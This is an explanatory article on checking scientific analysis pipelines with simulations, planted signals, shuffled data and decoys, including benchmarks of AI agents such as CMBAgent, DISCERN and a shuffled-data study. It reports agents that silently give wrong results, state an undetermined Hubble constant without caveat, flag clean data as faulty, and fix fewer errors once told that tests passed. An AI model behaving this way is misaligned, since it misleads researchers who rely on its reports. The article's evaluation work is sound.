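| Correct | 50 | 50 | 50 | Flat |
| Half as wide as it should be | 200 | 25 | 200 | U-shaped |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 1 | 100 | 1 | Humped |
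| Too high by half a standard deviation | 125 | 45 | 15 | Sloping down |

When the posterior is too narrow, the true value often lies above or below nearly all the samples, so ranks pile up at both ends. Talts and colleagues produced this U shape by drawing a regression coefficient from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting the model with a prior standard deviation of 1. When the posterior is too wide, the true value usually lies near the middle of the samples. When the posterior is too high, most samples lie above the true value, so the true value gets a low rank.

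A U shape can also come from how the software draws samples. Many programs generate each new sample by taking a step from the previous one, so neighbouring samples are similar and ranks collect at the ends. Keeping only one of every few samples, known as thinning, removes this effect.

The histogram can miss small errors. When Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximate method for mapping HIV in Kenya, every bin stayed within the band across 1,000 simulations, but a plot of the cumulative counts showed a slight bias.

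### What the ranks can miss

A program that ignores the data and returns the prior can pass SBC. The true values and the program's samples both come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the true value tends to rank high when the simulated data are high and low when they are low. These errors cancel when the ranks are combined, so the histogram is flat.

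They recommend ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters, such as the joint likelihood, which measures how probable the whole data set is under given parameter values. The researcher calculates it for the true value and for each sample, then ranks the results as before. If the samples come from the prior, the data are usually more probable under the true value than under the samples, so the true value's likelihood ranks too high. In a model with two parameters and three data points, this check revealed the fault after a handful of simulations.

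An agent is more likely to lose some of the data than to ignore all of it. When Modrák and colleagues made the program skip one of three data points, checking the joint likelihood reliably revealed the fault after about 20 simulations. When the program skipped one of 20, the discrepancy in the joint likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations, but checking the likelihood of the missing point alone revealed the fault relatively quickly. A researcher who suspects a faulty join in the lake analysis could therefore rank each year's likelihood separately, though every added quantity raises the risk of a false alarm.

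Other quantities are sometimes more sensitive than the likelihood. In a case adapted from a Stan users' forum, a formula for transforming parameters had an exponent that was off by one. The results were only somewhat biased, so an informal look would probably have missed the mistake. Ranking one of the parameters, or the prior density, exposed it faster than ranking the likelihood did.

SBC also misses any mistake that the simulator shares with the fitting code. If an agent takes a column of variances for standard deviations, it may write the same error into both programs, and the ranks will not reveal it. *Benchmarking Exact, GP-Emulated, and Simulation-Based Inference for Late-Time Cosmology* (2026) tested a neural network's posteriors on 50 simulated data sets with the same prior, physical model and noise model as the main analysis. Such a test can show whether the network learned to compute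 the posterior, but not whether the noise model describes the real measurements.

The simulator and the agent's analysis are less likely to share a mistake if someone else writes the simulator from the instrument's documentation, without seeing the agent's code. The simulated data may still be cleaner than real data, which is one reason to add artificial signals to real data instead.

Even with a realistic simulator, simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests the pipeline across the whole prior, including on data sets quite unlike the one at hand. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that checks the computation conditional on the observed data.

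### The CMBAgent study

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source system in which several agents plan and carry out astrophysical analyses. They gave it 14 computation tasks and four inference tasks.

The computation tasks required CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Three systems attempted each task ten times, for 420 runs in total. A run's score was the accuracy of its CAMB settings multiplied by the accuracy of its output curve, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A run without valid output scored zero.

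| System | Runs with valid output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | About 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

Rawat and Flek sorted the runs into four classes: no valid output, wrong settings, wrong computation despite acceptable settings, and correct. GPT-4o-mini on its own produced no valid output in about 91% of its runs. CMBAgent without documentation silently made a wrong computation in about 47% of its runs. The "correct" class is generous, since a run needed to score only 0.5 for its settings and 0.5 for its curve.

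Even with CAMB's documentation, CMBAgent failed silently on two tasks. On one, which scored 0.09, most runs omitted an option and produced curves wrong by a factor of about 100,000. Every run also left out part of the signal. On the other, which scored 0.02, CMBAgent correctly calculated a value for each angular scale but then averaged them into a single number. The documentation didn't cover these final steps, but comparison with the reference curve exposed both failures.

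For the inference tasks, CMBAgent worked in a longer mode with planning, criticism and retries, and had five attempts at each task. The score measures how close its estimates came to published values, and is zero for an estimate three or more published standard errors away.

| Task | Score | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Supernova distances | 0.97 | Reported a Hubble constant that the data cannot determine |
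| Rotation of the galaxy NGC 3198 | 0.05 | Estimates of dark matter mass differed by a factor of almost 1,000 |
| Masses and radii of exoplanets | 0.73 | Runs disagreed about the relation for giant planets |
| Galaxies acting as gravitational lenses | 0.00 | Four of the five runs produced no usable output |

CMBAgent didn't warn of any of these problems in its reports. In the galaxy task, a heavier but less concentrated dark matter halo can produce a similar rotation curve, and three of the five runs returned implausible concentrations without flagging them.

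The scores measure agreement with the literature, so they need careful reading. The one lensing run that finished gave a ratio of 1.05, only 3% above the published 1.019, but scored zero because the published uncertainty is so small. The supernova task scored 0.97 because the score did not include the Hubble constant.

GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, also ran inside both versions of CMBAgent in the computation tasks, according to the paper's conclusion. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

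### A Hubble constant that the data cannot determine

The supernova task was to find the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, H₀, which measures how fast the universe is expanding now. Type Ia supernovae all have nearly the same true brightness, so fainter ones are farther away. But astronomers need to know that true brightness to calculate the distances.

If H₀ were 10% higher, every supernova with a given redshift (the stretching of its light) would be about 9% closer and would look 0.21 magnitudes brighter (5 log₁₀ 1.1). If the supernovae were also intrinsically 0.21 magnitudes fainter, the observations would be identical. The observations therefore can't determine H₀ without separate information about the supernovae's intrinsic brightness. They can still determine the share of dark energy, because it changes the shape of the curve of brightness against redshift.

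CMBAgent's average estimate for dark energy was 0.722, close to the published 0.720. But one representative run also reported H₀ as 69.99 ± 0.34, as if it were a measurement from the data. Rawat and Flek say that this posterior merely reflects the prior, which was flat between 50 and 90. That can't be the whole explanation, because such a prior has a standard deviation of 40/√12, or about 11.5, far larger than 0.34. More probably, the input file listed distances that already assumed an H₀ near 70, and the agent recovered that assumption.

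The study also faults the agent for adding H₀ to the fit without being told to, although the prompt in the appendix includes that instruction. The agent's actual mistake was reporting the number without a warning.

A recovery test can reveal the error in this posterior if the simulator reproduces how the file was made. The researcher draws H₀ uniformly between 50 and 90, simulates the apparent brightness of the supernovae, and converts it into distances using the intrinsic brightness that makes H₀ equal 70. The agent would then report about 70.0 ± 0.3 every time, even when the true value was 60. In an SBC histogram with 1,000 simulations and 20 bins, more than 480 ranks would fall into the first bin and about as many into the last.

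A simpler simulator that calculated the distances directly from H₀ would hide the fault. The agent would recover every value, because the simulator and the fitting code would both treat the true brightness as known.

A corrected pipeline would include the true brightness as another unknown. Without other information about that brightness, the posterior for H₀ would be essentially the same as the prior. That posterior is correct and would pass SBC, so the researcher also needs to compare its width with the prior's. If the widths are equal, the data have added no information about H₀.

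### Tests of newer models

In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) built a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 turns a written description of a Bayesian model into a program that samples the model's posterior. The system assembles the program from ready-made components, checks it, and sends it back for correction if it fails. They tested the system on 136 models, with 100 simulated data sets for each. Every program passed the system's checks within five attempts, and 135 met a strict standard of agreement with reference programs where these existed. For most models, the 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time.

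The checks contributed much of this reliability. Zou and colleagues switched them off, had the system write 80 programs for 16 of the models, and then applied the checks. Only 43 programs passed a review for common coding mistakes, and 28 of those also passed when run on simulated data. Since these are the system's own checks, a failure doesn't prove that the posterior was wrong. Zou and colleagues also warn that a program can pass every check and still contain a silent error. The system also has difficulty telling a coding mistake from a parameter that the data barely determine, as in the supernova task.

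In those tests, the simulated data always followed the model that the program was meant to fit, but real data may not. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 test cases with 14 types of mistake, such as a program that assumes a bell curve for data with many outliers. SBC flagged 5% of the faulty programs and 5% of the correct ones, so it was useless for detecting these mistakes. It failed because each program simulated its own test data, so a faulty program's data followed the same wrong assumption.

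Comparing the fitted model with the real data worked better. A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the fitted model and compares features such as the spread or the number of zeros with those of the real data. Together with checks on the sampling, these checks flagged 62% of the faulty programs, with a 2% false alarm rate. Xu and colleagues raised the detection rate to 88% by also comparing predictions for unseen data with those of the correct program, but a researcher would not normally have the correct program.

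They then asked nine language models to write 45 programs each from neutral descriptions. Among the programs that ran, the statistical model was wrong for the data in 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 24% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 34% of GPT-5.1's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's. Tests that checked only whether a program ran and returned numbers in the right format caught none of these errors.

Passing such tests can even make language models less likely to fix mistakes. In a separate experiment with planted mistakes that were invisible in the code, models fixed 36% of them without specific feedback, 27% when told that the program had passed all its unit tests, and 46% when shown the results of the statistical checks.

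However, good predictions can't replace a recovery test. *AutoStan* (2026) describes an agent that improves Bayesian models using a score for how well they predict unseen data. In the supernova task, a low H₀ with bright supernovae and a high H₀ with faint ones predict the same observations, so both would get the same score.

Running SBC on an entire agent with 1,000 simulations would take 1,000 agent runs. It takes far fewer agent runs to apply SBC to the agent's saved script and repeat a recovery test with the agent itself perhaps a dozen times. An SBC result can also carry over to another analysis with the same model, prior and data preparation. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reused one to avoid a computationally demanding second calibration, but treated it as an approximation because the input data differed. If the agent rewrites the model or the data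 preparation, the researcher needs to run SBC again.

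## Signals planted in real data

An injection is an artificial signal of known properties that a researcher adds to real data. The data keep their real noise, with all its gaps and drifts. A full simulation uses artificial noise too, so it leaves out any fault in the instrument or the records that its designer doesn't know about.

Suppose a researcher adds a warming trend of 0.20 °C per decade to the water temperatures in the real lake table and runs the pipeline on both versions. Nobody knows the lake's true trend, but the slope from the altered table should exceed the slope from the original by 0.20. If the agent has picked the air-temperature column, the difference will be zero. If the file is in Fahrenheit and the agent labels the slope as Celsius, the difference will be 0.36.

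However, the check misses the blank winter rows, because they distort both slopes by the same amount and the difference is still 0.20. An injection shows how the pipeline responds to an added signal, but not whether a trend already in the data is real.

### Kepler's artificial planets

NASA's Kepler space telescope looked for planets by measuring the brightness of stars. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, which astronomers call a transit. An Earth-sized planet dims a star like the Sun by less than 0.01%, so Kepler's scientists needed to know how many such dips their software missed. They tested it as follows:

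1. Choose a star and give it an imaginary planet. For one catalogue, *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII. The First Fully Uniform Catalog* (2015), the team gave each star one planet, with a radius between 0.25 and 20 times the Earth's and an orbit of 0.5 to 500 days.
2. Calculate when the planet would cross the star and how much light it would block, and darken the star's pixels accordingly.
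3. Run the pipeline, which turns the pixels into a light curve (a record of brightness over time), cleans it and searches for repeating dips. A signal must reach 7.1 times the noise to count as a detection.
4. Pass the detections to the Robovetter, a program that decides which ones look like planets.
5. Calculate the share of injected planets that survive, for each size and orbit.

The share of injected signals that the pipeline recovers is its completeness. Because the signal enters at the pixels, the test covers every later step. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) describes one way those steps lose planets. After finding a signal, the pipeline deletes the observations that contributed to it before searching again, and this deletion can remove part of another planet's signal. The Robovetter also loses some signals. It passed about 90% of the weakest injected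 signals that reached it and about 98% of the strongest.

Astronomers can use completeness to correct a count of planets. If the pipeline recovers 870 of 1,000 injections, its completeness is 87%. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 85% to 89%. If the same pipeline detects 26 real planets, the best estimate of the true number is 26/0.87, or about 30. Chance adds an uncertainty of about two planets either way, which more injections won't reduce. This corrects only for planets that the software missed. Most planets never pass between their star and the Earth, so the estimate excludes them.

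The correction also assumes that the injected planets resemble the real ones. Suppose the 870 recoveries consist of 812 out of 855 large planets (95%) and 58 out of 145 small ones (40%). If 20 of the 26 real detections are large and six are small, the estimate becomes 20/0.95 + 6/0.40, or about 36 planets instead of 30.

Detection can depend as much on the star as on the planet. With one injection per star, the team could measure only an average over many stars, so they ran a second experiment that added many thousands of signals to the finished light curves of fewer stars. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII. A Fully Automated Catalog* (2017) reports that completeness varied significantly from star to star. The second experiment skipped the pixel-processing steps, and *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) warns that it covered too few stars to reveal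 everything that affects detection.

Completeness doesn't measure false alarms, so Kepler's scientists also searched data in which no real planet should appear. They inverted light curves, which turns a planet's dips into bumps that the search ignores. They also scrambled light curves by rearranging long blocks of time, so a planet's dips no longer repeat at regular intervals. Any "planet" the pipeline finds in such data is a false alarm. If it finds three in the inverted light curves of the stars in the example, about three of the 26 detections are probably false, and the estimate falls to 23/0.87, or about 26.

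Kepler needed both inversion and scrambling because each hides some kinds of noise. A pixel that suddenly loses sensitivity produces a drop in brightness, which inversion turns into a harmless rise. Scrambling keeps the drop, but it breaks up noise that repeats regularly over several years, and inversion preserves that noise.

### Hardware injections

A gravitational wave slightly changes the lengths of the two perpendicular arms of a detector such as LIGO. LIGO's scientists can add an artificial signal to the recorded data, which is called a software injection. They can also make a hardware injection by moving a mirror at the end of an arm to mimic the effect of a real wave.

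Software injections are easy to repeat in large numbers, so they are better for measuring sensitivity. Hardware injections test the instrument as well as the analysis, and they show whether the software injections are realistic. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how LIGO now makes hardware injections. The pressure of a laser's light pushes on the mirror, and a sensor measures the reflected beam, so scientists can compare the recovered signal with the one they actually injected instead of the one they meant to inject.

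LIGO has made thousands of hardware injections at times that analysts can look up, according to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014). It has also made a few blind injections, which it kept secret from the analysts until they finished their search.

### The "Big Dog"

The best-known blind injection took place on 16 September 2010, five years before the first detection of a gravitational wave. The analysts at LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, had agreed in advance that a few colleagues could secretly inject signals, or none, and would record what they had done in a sealed envelope.

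Staff at the detectors noticed a strong signal within about a minute. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog. They treated it as real and alerted partner telescopes, which looked for an afterglow and found none.

The analysts then estimated how often noise alone would produce such a match between Hanford and Livingston. They shifted one site's data in time, so any remaining matches had to be accidental. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) describe the calculation in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*. Repeated shifts produced the equivalent of 200,000 years of data, which contained five accidental matches at least as strong as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. The search covered six categories of event, so the team divided the 40,000 years by six and reported a false alarm rate of one in 7,000 years.

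All five matches paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. When the team left out eight seconds of data around the candidate, no match was as strong as the candidate. Excluding the candidate makes sense if it is a real wave, but could exaggerate its significance if it is a burst of noise. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, estimates that excluding it would have lowered the false alarm rate by a factor of roughly 100. Because of the blind injection, the collaborations had to consider this question before a real discovery depended on it.

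The search methods also gave different results. A separate search for short bursts of any shape estimated that noise would produce such an event once every 3.27 years, according to slides by Hayama (2011). It reported no detection because its threshold was once every eight years.

The collaborations wrote a paper claiming evidence for the first direct detection, and an internal committee checked the work. The collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

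The analysts had found the signal at the right time but described it as two merging black holes in Canis Major. The envelope listed a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, they traced the disagreement to bugs in the injection software. According to LIGO's account, the software used an outdated model of the wave and reversed the sign of the signal sent to one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the correct values. A researcher who plants a signal for an AI agent should likewise check the altered file before counting a disagreement as the agent's mistake.

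### What blind injections cost

An open injection tests whether a pipeline can detect a signal. A blind injection also tests the people or agents who must notice the signal, look for other explanations and judge whether the evidence is strong enough, all without knowing that the signal was planted. LIGO (2017) says in a set of slides that the possibility of a fake guards against confirmation bias, because it gives even the most hopeful scientist a reason to doubt.

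Organizers must also keep the injection secret until the analysis is finished. In an earlier LIGO exercise, the injected signal happened to fall in a period of strong ground vibration, which the main search excluded. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the organizers revealed the injection before the analysts had examined candidates from excluded periods. The exercise therefore couldn't show how the analysts would have handled the candidate without knowing it was injected.

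The Big Dog occupied the collaborations for six months and used time on outside telescopes. The review calls the effort extreme. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, one scientist recalls swinging between exhilaration and exhaustion every day while wondering whether it was all a joke.

Blind injections can also cast doubt on real discoveries. When the first gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, one scientist immediately concluded that somebody had made an injection without flagging it, according to LIGO's *New Territory*. Biwer and colleagues reported that LIGO had made no blind injections in that observing run and planned none for the future. Analysts have since had plenty of practice with real detections.

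Most of these burdens are much smaller with an AI agent. A researcher can repeat a blind injection many times overnight, as long as the agent can't publish its result or order a follow-up experiment.

### Salt in dark-matter detectors

Physicists who search for dark matter expect very few signals, so small changes to the rules for accepting events can create or remove a discovery. They often hide the most interesting events from themselves until they have settled those rules. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) calls this method simple and robust, but the method can leave detector faults unnoticed among the hidden events. The alternative is salting, which adds fake events to the data. The analysts see all the data but don't know which events are fake.

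The LUX experiment, a tank of liquid xenon deep underground, began adding fake dark matter events, called salt, to its data in December 2014. A particle that hits a xenon atom produces a flash of light and then a second signal from freed electrons. The team made the fake events by combining both kinds of pulse from calibration data that the analysts hadn't seen. It added about 100 of them, according to *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019). *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016) explains that someone outside the collaboration held the list of event times until the analysts had settled their selection rules and statistical models. The team then removed the salt and calculated its result. LUX's successor, LZ, also used salting in its 2023–24 run.

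The fakes have to be convincing, and small details can give them away. CDMSlite, a search for lighter dark-matter particles, numbered its events in order, which made it awkward to insert extra ones. The team therefore replaced randomly chosen events with fake ones, called salt. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports that unblinding revealed 393 fakes. After all the selection rules, 105 of them remained in the signal region, alongside 401 real events. An AI agent could search for clues to which data are fake far faster than a person, and a planted row with too many decimal places or an out-of-sequence number might be enough to identify it.

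Replacing real events with planted ones (salt) removes the real events from the search, so the team must restore them afterwards or allow for the loss.

### Mutations written into real reads

BamSurgeon, an open-source program, plants mutations in real DNA sequencing data. At a selected position in the genome, it changes the DNA letter in a chosen share of the reads that cover it. For a mutation present in 20% of the DNA, it would alter about 10 of 50 reads. It then realigns the altered reads to the reference genome and puts them back in the dataset. The dataset keeps the sequencing machine's real errors and uneven coverage, which a simulator would have to imitate.

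The ICGC-TCGA DREAM Somatic Mutation Calling Challenge, a public contest for software that finds cancer mutations, used BamSurgeon to make artificial tumours. The method randomly divides reads from a cancer-free sample into two sets. One set represents the patient's healthy DNA, and BamSurgeon adds mutations to the other to create the tumour. Both sets contain the person's inherited variants, so the planted mutations should be the only real differences between them. The organizers could then score each team's list of mutations against the planted ones.

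The planted mutations don't test the laboratory steps that physical spike-ins do, and they have only the features the programmer thought to include. A pipeline that finds 95% of planted single-letter changes may find a much smaller share of a real tumour's complicated rearrangements.

### Planted problems for AI agents

The same approach can test whether an AI agent notices that something is wrong with its data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 203 tasks based on public life-science data sets. Every version of a task had the same instructions, so the wording didn't reveal whether there was a problem. The agents had no internet access.

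In the first group of 79 tasks, the agent had to judge whether the data were fit for analysis. The researchers planted faults in 64 of them, such as coordinates from the wrong version of the human genome. Another eight were clean, and seven were borderline cases without a fault. One borderline case includes a sample from a severely ill COVID-19 patient that looks like a technical failure but reflects real biology, so the agent should keep it.

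The second group of 102 tasks tests the analysis itself. In one task, the agent must find stretches of the genome that carry a particular chemical mark. This mark is broad, but the software's default setting suits narrow ones. With the default, the program runs normally and returns a list that looks complete but breaks up the marked regions and underestimates their total size.

The third group contains 22 evidence summaries from which the agent can propose a hypothesis. In some, the researchers altered a well-known result, for example by reversing the direction of a gene's effect on a disease, and recalculated the supporting statistics to match. They first asked each model what it expected, and counted only cases where the evidence contradicted its answer.

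The table shows scores out of 100 for the first group. For the third group, it shows how often each model followed surprising evidence, some of which was altered and some real.

| Model | Handling problems | Judging clean data | Followed surprising evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 42 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87 | 54 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 82 | 62 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 46 | 21% |
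| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77 | 54 | 43% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73 | 58 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 25 | 36% |

False alarms were very common, and the models accepted clean data in only 19 of 64 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which handled problems best, accepted one of its eight clean data sets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Eight data sets per model are too few for a firm ranking, but a test with only planted faults would have made Astra look like the most reliable judge of data.

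Noticing a problem also didn't guarantee a sound conclusion. In the second group, agents received full marks for recognizing the problem in 425 attempts, but in 126 of these (30%) they received only half marks for reflecting it in their conclusions. A researcher who plants a fault therefore needs to read the agent's final claim as well as its warnings.

Huang and colleagues tested each stage separately, so their results don't show how often a planted fault would survive a whole analysis. Few other tests combine real data with planted problems. The paper compares *DISCERN* with seven other benchmarks. Three use only measured data, and the paper identifies no planted problems in them. The other four rely at least partly on synthetic or simulated data.

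The scores for surprising evidence are the hardest to interpret. An agent is right to distrust a reversed gene effect when the researchers reversed it themselves, but the same distrust would make it miss a real surprise. Astra's caution doesn't seem to have been specific to the altered results, because it proposed a hypothesis in only one of the 20 cases that counted, and some of those cases contained unaltered evidence.

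## Null data and decoys as tests for false discoveries

Null data are data from which researchers have removed the effect they are looking for, as in Kepler's scrambled light curves. There is nothing to find, so anything the pipeline detects is a false discovery.

The easiest way to make null data is to shuffle real data. If a researcher assigns a lake's yearly temperatures to the years at random, any trend that remains is due to chance. A pipeline that tests for a trend at the 5% significance level should find one in about 5% of the shuffled tables.

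### What a shuffle must preserve

A pipeline can pass a test on shuffled data and still find false trends. Lakes hold heat, so a warm year often follows another warm year, but an ordinary regression treats the years as independent. If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.5, a regression on a long record will find a significant trend in about 26% of lakes that have none. Shuffling single years destroys the correlation, so the regression finds a trend in only 5% of the shuffled tables and passes the test. If the researcher shuffles blocks of ten years instead, most of the correlation survives and the regression finds trends in well over 5% of the tables.

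The same problem arises when a medical table has ten rows for each patient. Shuffling the treatment labels row by row gives each patient a mixture of drug and placebo, so a pipeline that mistakes ten rows for ten patients will pass. The shuffle should break only the link under test, so the researcher should shuffle the labels between whole patients. The same pipeline would then fail.

### Brain scans of people at rest

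A functional MRI scanner records changes in blood flow in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Software then looks for clusters of neighbouring voxels that become more active during a task. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) analysed resting scans of 499 healthy people as though they had been performing tasks at set times. The study ran about three million group analyses on random groups of 20 or 40 of these people, with three widely used packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI.

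At most 5% of the analyses should have found an active cluster, but with some settings up to 70% did. The packages assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the software allows for. Simulated noise built on the same assumption would have hidden the fault. A permutation test mostly kept to the 5% rate. It compares the real result with results obtained by shuffling the group labels, which leaves each person's scan intact.

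Critics objected that a resting brain is still active, so some of the "false" activity could be real. That can't explain the whole result, because the software also found too many differences when Eklund's team compared random groups of resting people with each other. The team at first overstated the consequences for published work, writing that the results called about 40,000 studies into question. They corrected this, and Nichols later estimated that the most serious problem affected about 3,500.

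### Outcomes that a treatment cannot affect

People who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't, and a shuffle removes this difference along with the treatment's effect. Epidemiologists can instead leave the records unshuffled and check whether the treatment appears to affect a negative-control outcome, one that it cannot affect. Jackson and colleagues (2006) used a similar check for flu vaccination in people over 65. Vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die during the flu season. But they were 61% less likely to die before it began, when the vaccine had almost no flu to prevent, evidently because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

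With enough negative controls, researchers can measure the bias and allow for it. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, ran three published study designs on drugs that nobody believes cause the outcome in question. They fitted a bell curve to the resulting estimates, which should have centred on zero effect, and used its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* to recalculate the significance of new results. This is called empirical calibration. For a new estimate *b* with standard error *s*, the calibrated test statistic is

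*z* = (*b* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *s*²)

Suppose a pipeline reports that a drug raises a risk by 50%. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate *b* is 0.405. If its standard error *s* is 0.10, the ordinary test statistic is 4.05, which is very strong evidence of an effect. But if the estimates for the negative controls have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the calibrated statistic is 0.305/√0.05, or 1.36, and the p-value rises from about 0.00005 to 0.17.

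Schuemie and colleagues estimated that at least 54% of the significant findings in the literature they examined would no longer be significant after such a correction. The estimate depends on the negative controls having the same kinds of bias as the real question. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) argued that the biases may differ, in which case calibration can make a result worse. For example, a drug for a mild allergy may be a poor control for one that doctors give only to very sick patients.

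### Decoys in protein searches

Proteomics laboratories include null cases in every analysis. They cut proteins into short pieces called peptides, and a mass spectrometer breaks up the peptides and weighs the fragments. Search software compares the resulting pattern, or spectrum, with a list of known sequences and always reports a best match, even if the right peptide isn't on the list.

In a target-decoy search, the laboratory searches a list of real protein sequences, called targets, and their reversed copies, called decoys. Reversal preserves the length and composition of the proteins, but the reversed proteins don't exist, so every decoy match is wrong. If a wrong match is equally likely to land on a target or a decoy, the number of decoy matches estimates the number of wrong target matches.

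Suppose 10,000 target matches and 100 decoy matches score above the cutoff. About 100 of the target matches are probably wrong, so the estimated false discovery rate, the share of reported discoveries that are false, is 100/10,000, or 1%. Chance affects both the number of decoy matches and the number of wrong target matches, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. With 5 decoy matches and 500 target matches, the estimate is also 1%, but the true rate could be above 2%.

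The rate applies only to the list the laboratory counted. Suppose the 9,900 correct matches come from 1,500 proteins, with several peptides from each, while the 100 wrong ones are spread across 100 other proteins. If an agent converted the peptide list into a protein list, it would report 1,600 proteins, about 6% of them wrong. It might still give the protein list's false discovery rate as 1%.

The estimate also fails if the software treats decoys differently from wrong targets. Many programs use machine learning to separate good matches from decoys, and a program that learns to recognize the decoys themselves will remove them but leave the wrong targets. Reversed sequences are poor models of near misses, such as a peptide that differs from the correct one by one amino acid.

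### Testing the error rates with entrapment

Researchers can check a program's stated error rate by adding sequences that are absent from the sample to the database it searches, without marking them as decoys. For a human sample, these could be plant proteins. This method, called entrapment, is similar to adding fake events, known as salt, to a dark-matter detector's data, because the program isn't given information that identifies the added sequences.

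If a program with a stated false discovery rate of 1% reports 10,000 peptides and 90 are traps, at least 0.9% of its discoveries are false. If the list it searched contains as many trap sequences as real ones, about 90 more wrong matches have probably landed on real sequences, so the rate is closer to 1.8%, above the stated 1%. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis using entrapment* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had used the first calculation as evidence that programs kept to their stated rates, although it gives only a lower bound.

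The team then used better estimates to test current programs. Programs for the older type of experiment, in which the instrument selects one peptide at a time, generally kept to their stated false discovery rates. In the newer type, the instrument breaks up many peptides at once. None of the three programs tested for this type kept to its stated rate on every data set, and their results were worse for single cells and for lists of proteins. An agent that runs one of these programs correctly and reports its stated 1% rate could therefore still be wrong.

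### An AI agent on shuffled data

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) used shuffled data to test a whole agent. The researchers gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 public data sets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes"). The agent analysed each data set 100 times in its original form and 100 times after the researchers had shuffled every column separately.

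The runs also included small changes that should not affect a competent analyst. The researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the names, or told the agent that they strongly believed the answer was "Yes" or "No". Each of the five changes appeared in 20 runs on the real data and 20 on the shuffled data.

The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the 100 answers, with replacement, and the data set passed if fewer than 5% of the samples had an average of 50 or less. The Overlap check compares the answers on the real and shuffled data. It turns each set of answers into a smooth curve with an area of 1 and measures the area that lies under both:

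OVL = ∫ min(*f*_real(*x*), *f*_shuffled(*x*)) d*x*

The overlap is 0 if the curves are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. If 70% of the answers on the real data fall in a range that the shuffled data never produce, the overlap can't exceed 0.30. A data set passed if its overlap was below 0.20.

| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
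| Does an instructor's beauty affect teaching ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes only |
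| Do group size and location affect contests between monkeys? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simpler page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Does having children make affairs less likely? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

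Five data sets passed both checks and six failed at least one. In five of the six failures, the agent's average answer on the real data was already "No", so there was no discovery to doubt. The schools question was the only one where the agent leaned towards "Yes" and the comparison with shuffled data gave a reason to distrust that answer. The average answer was slightly higher for this question than for the mortgage question, so the Yes check alone would not have separated them.

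Running the agent once would have given a user much less protection, since at least one run on every data set ended in "Yes". For eight of the 11 data sets, five to ten runs were usually enough to reach the same classification as 100. The mortgage question needed nearly all 100. Two or three runs can even make the evidence look stronger than it is, because if all of them land above 50, every random sample drawn from them will too.

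### Why the agent found effects in noise

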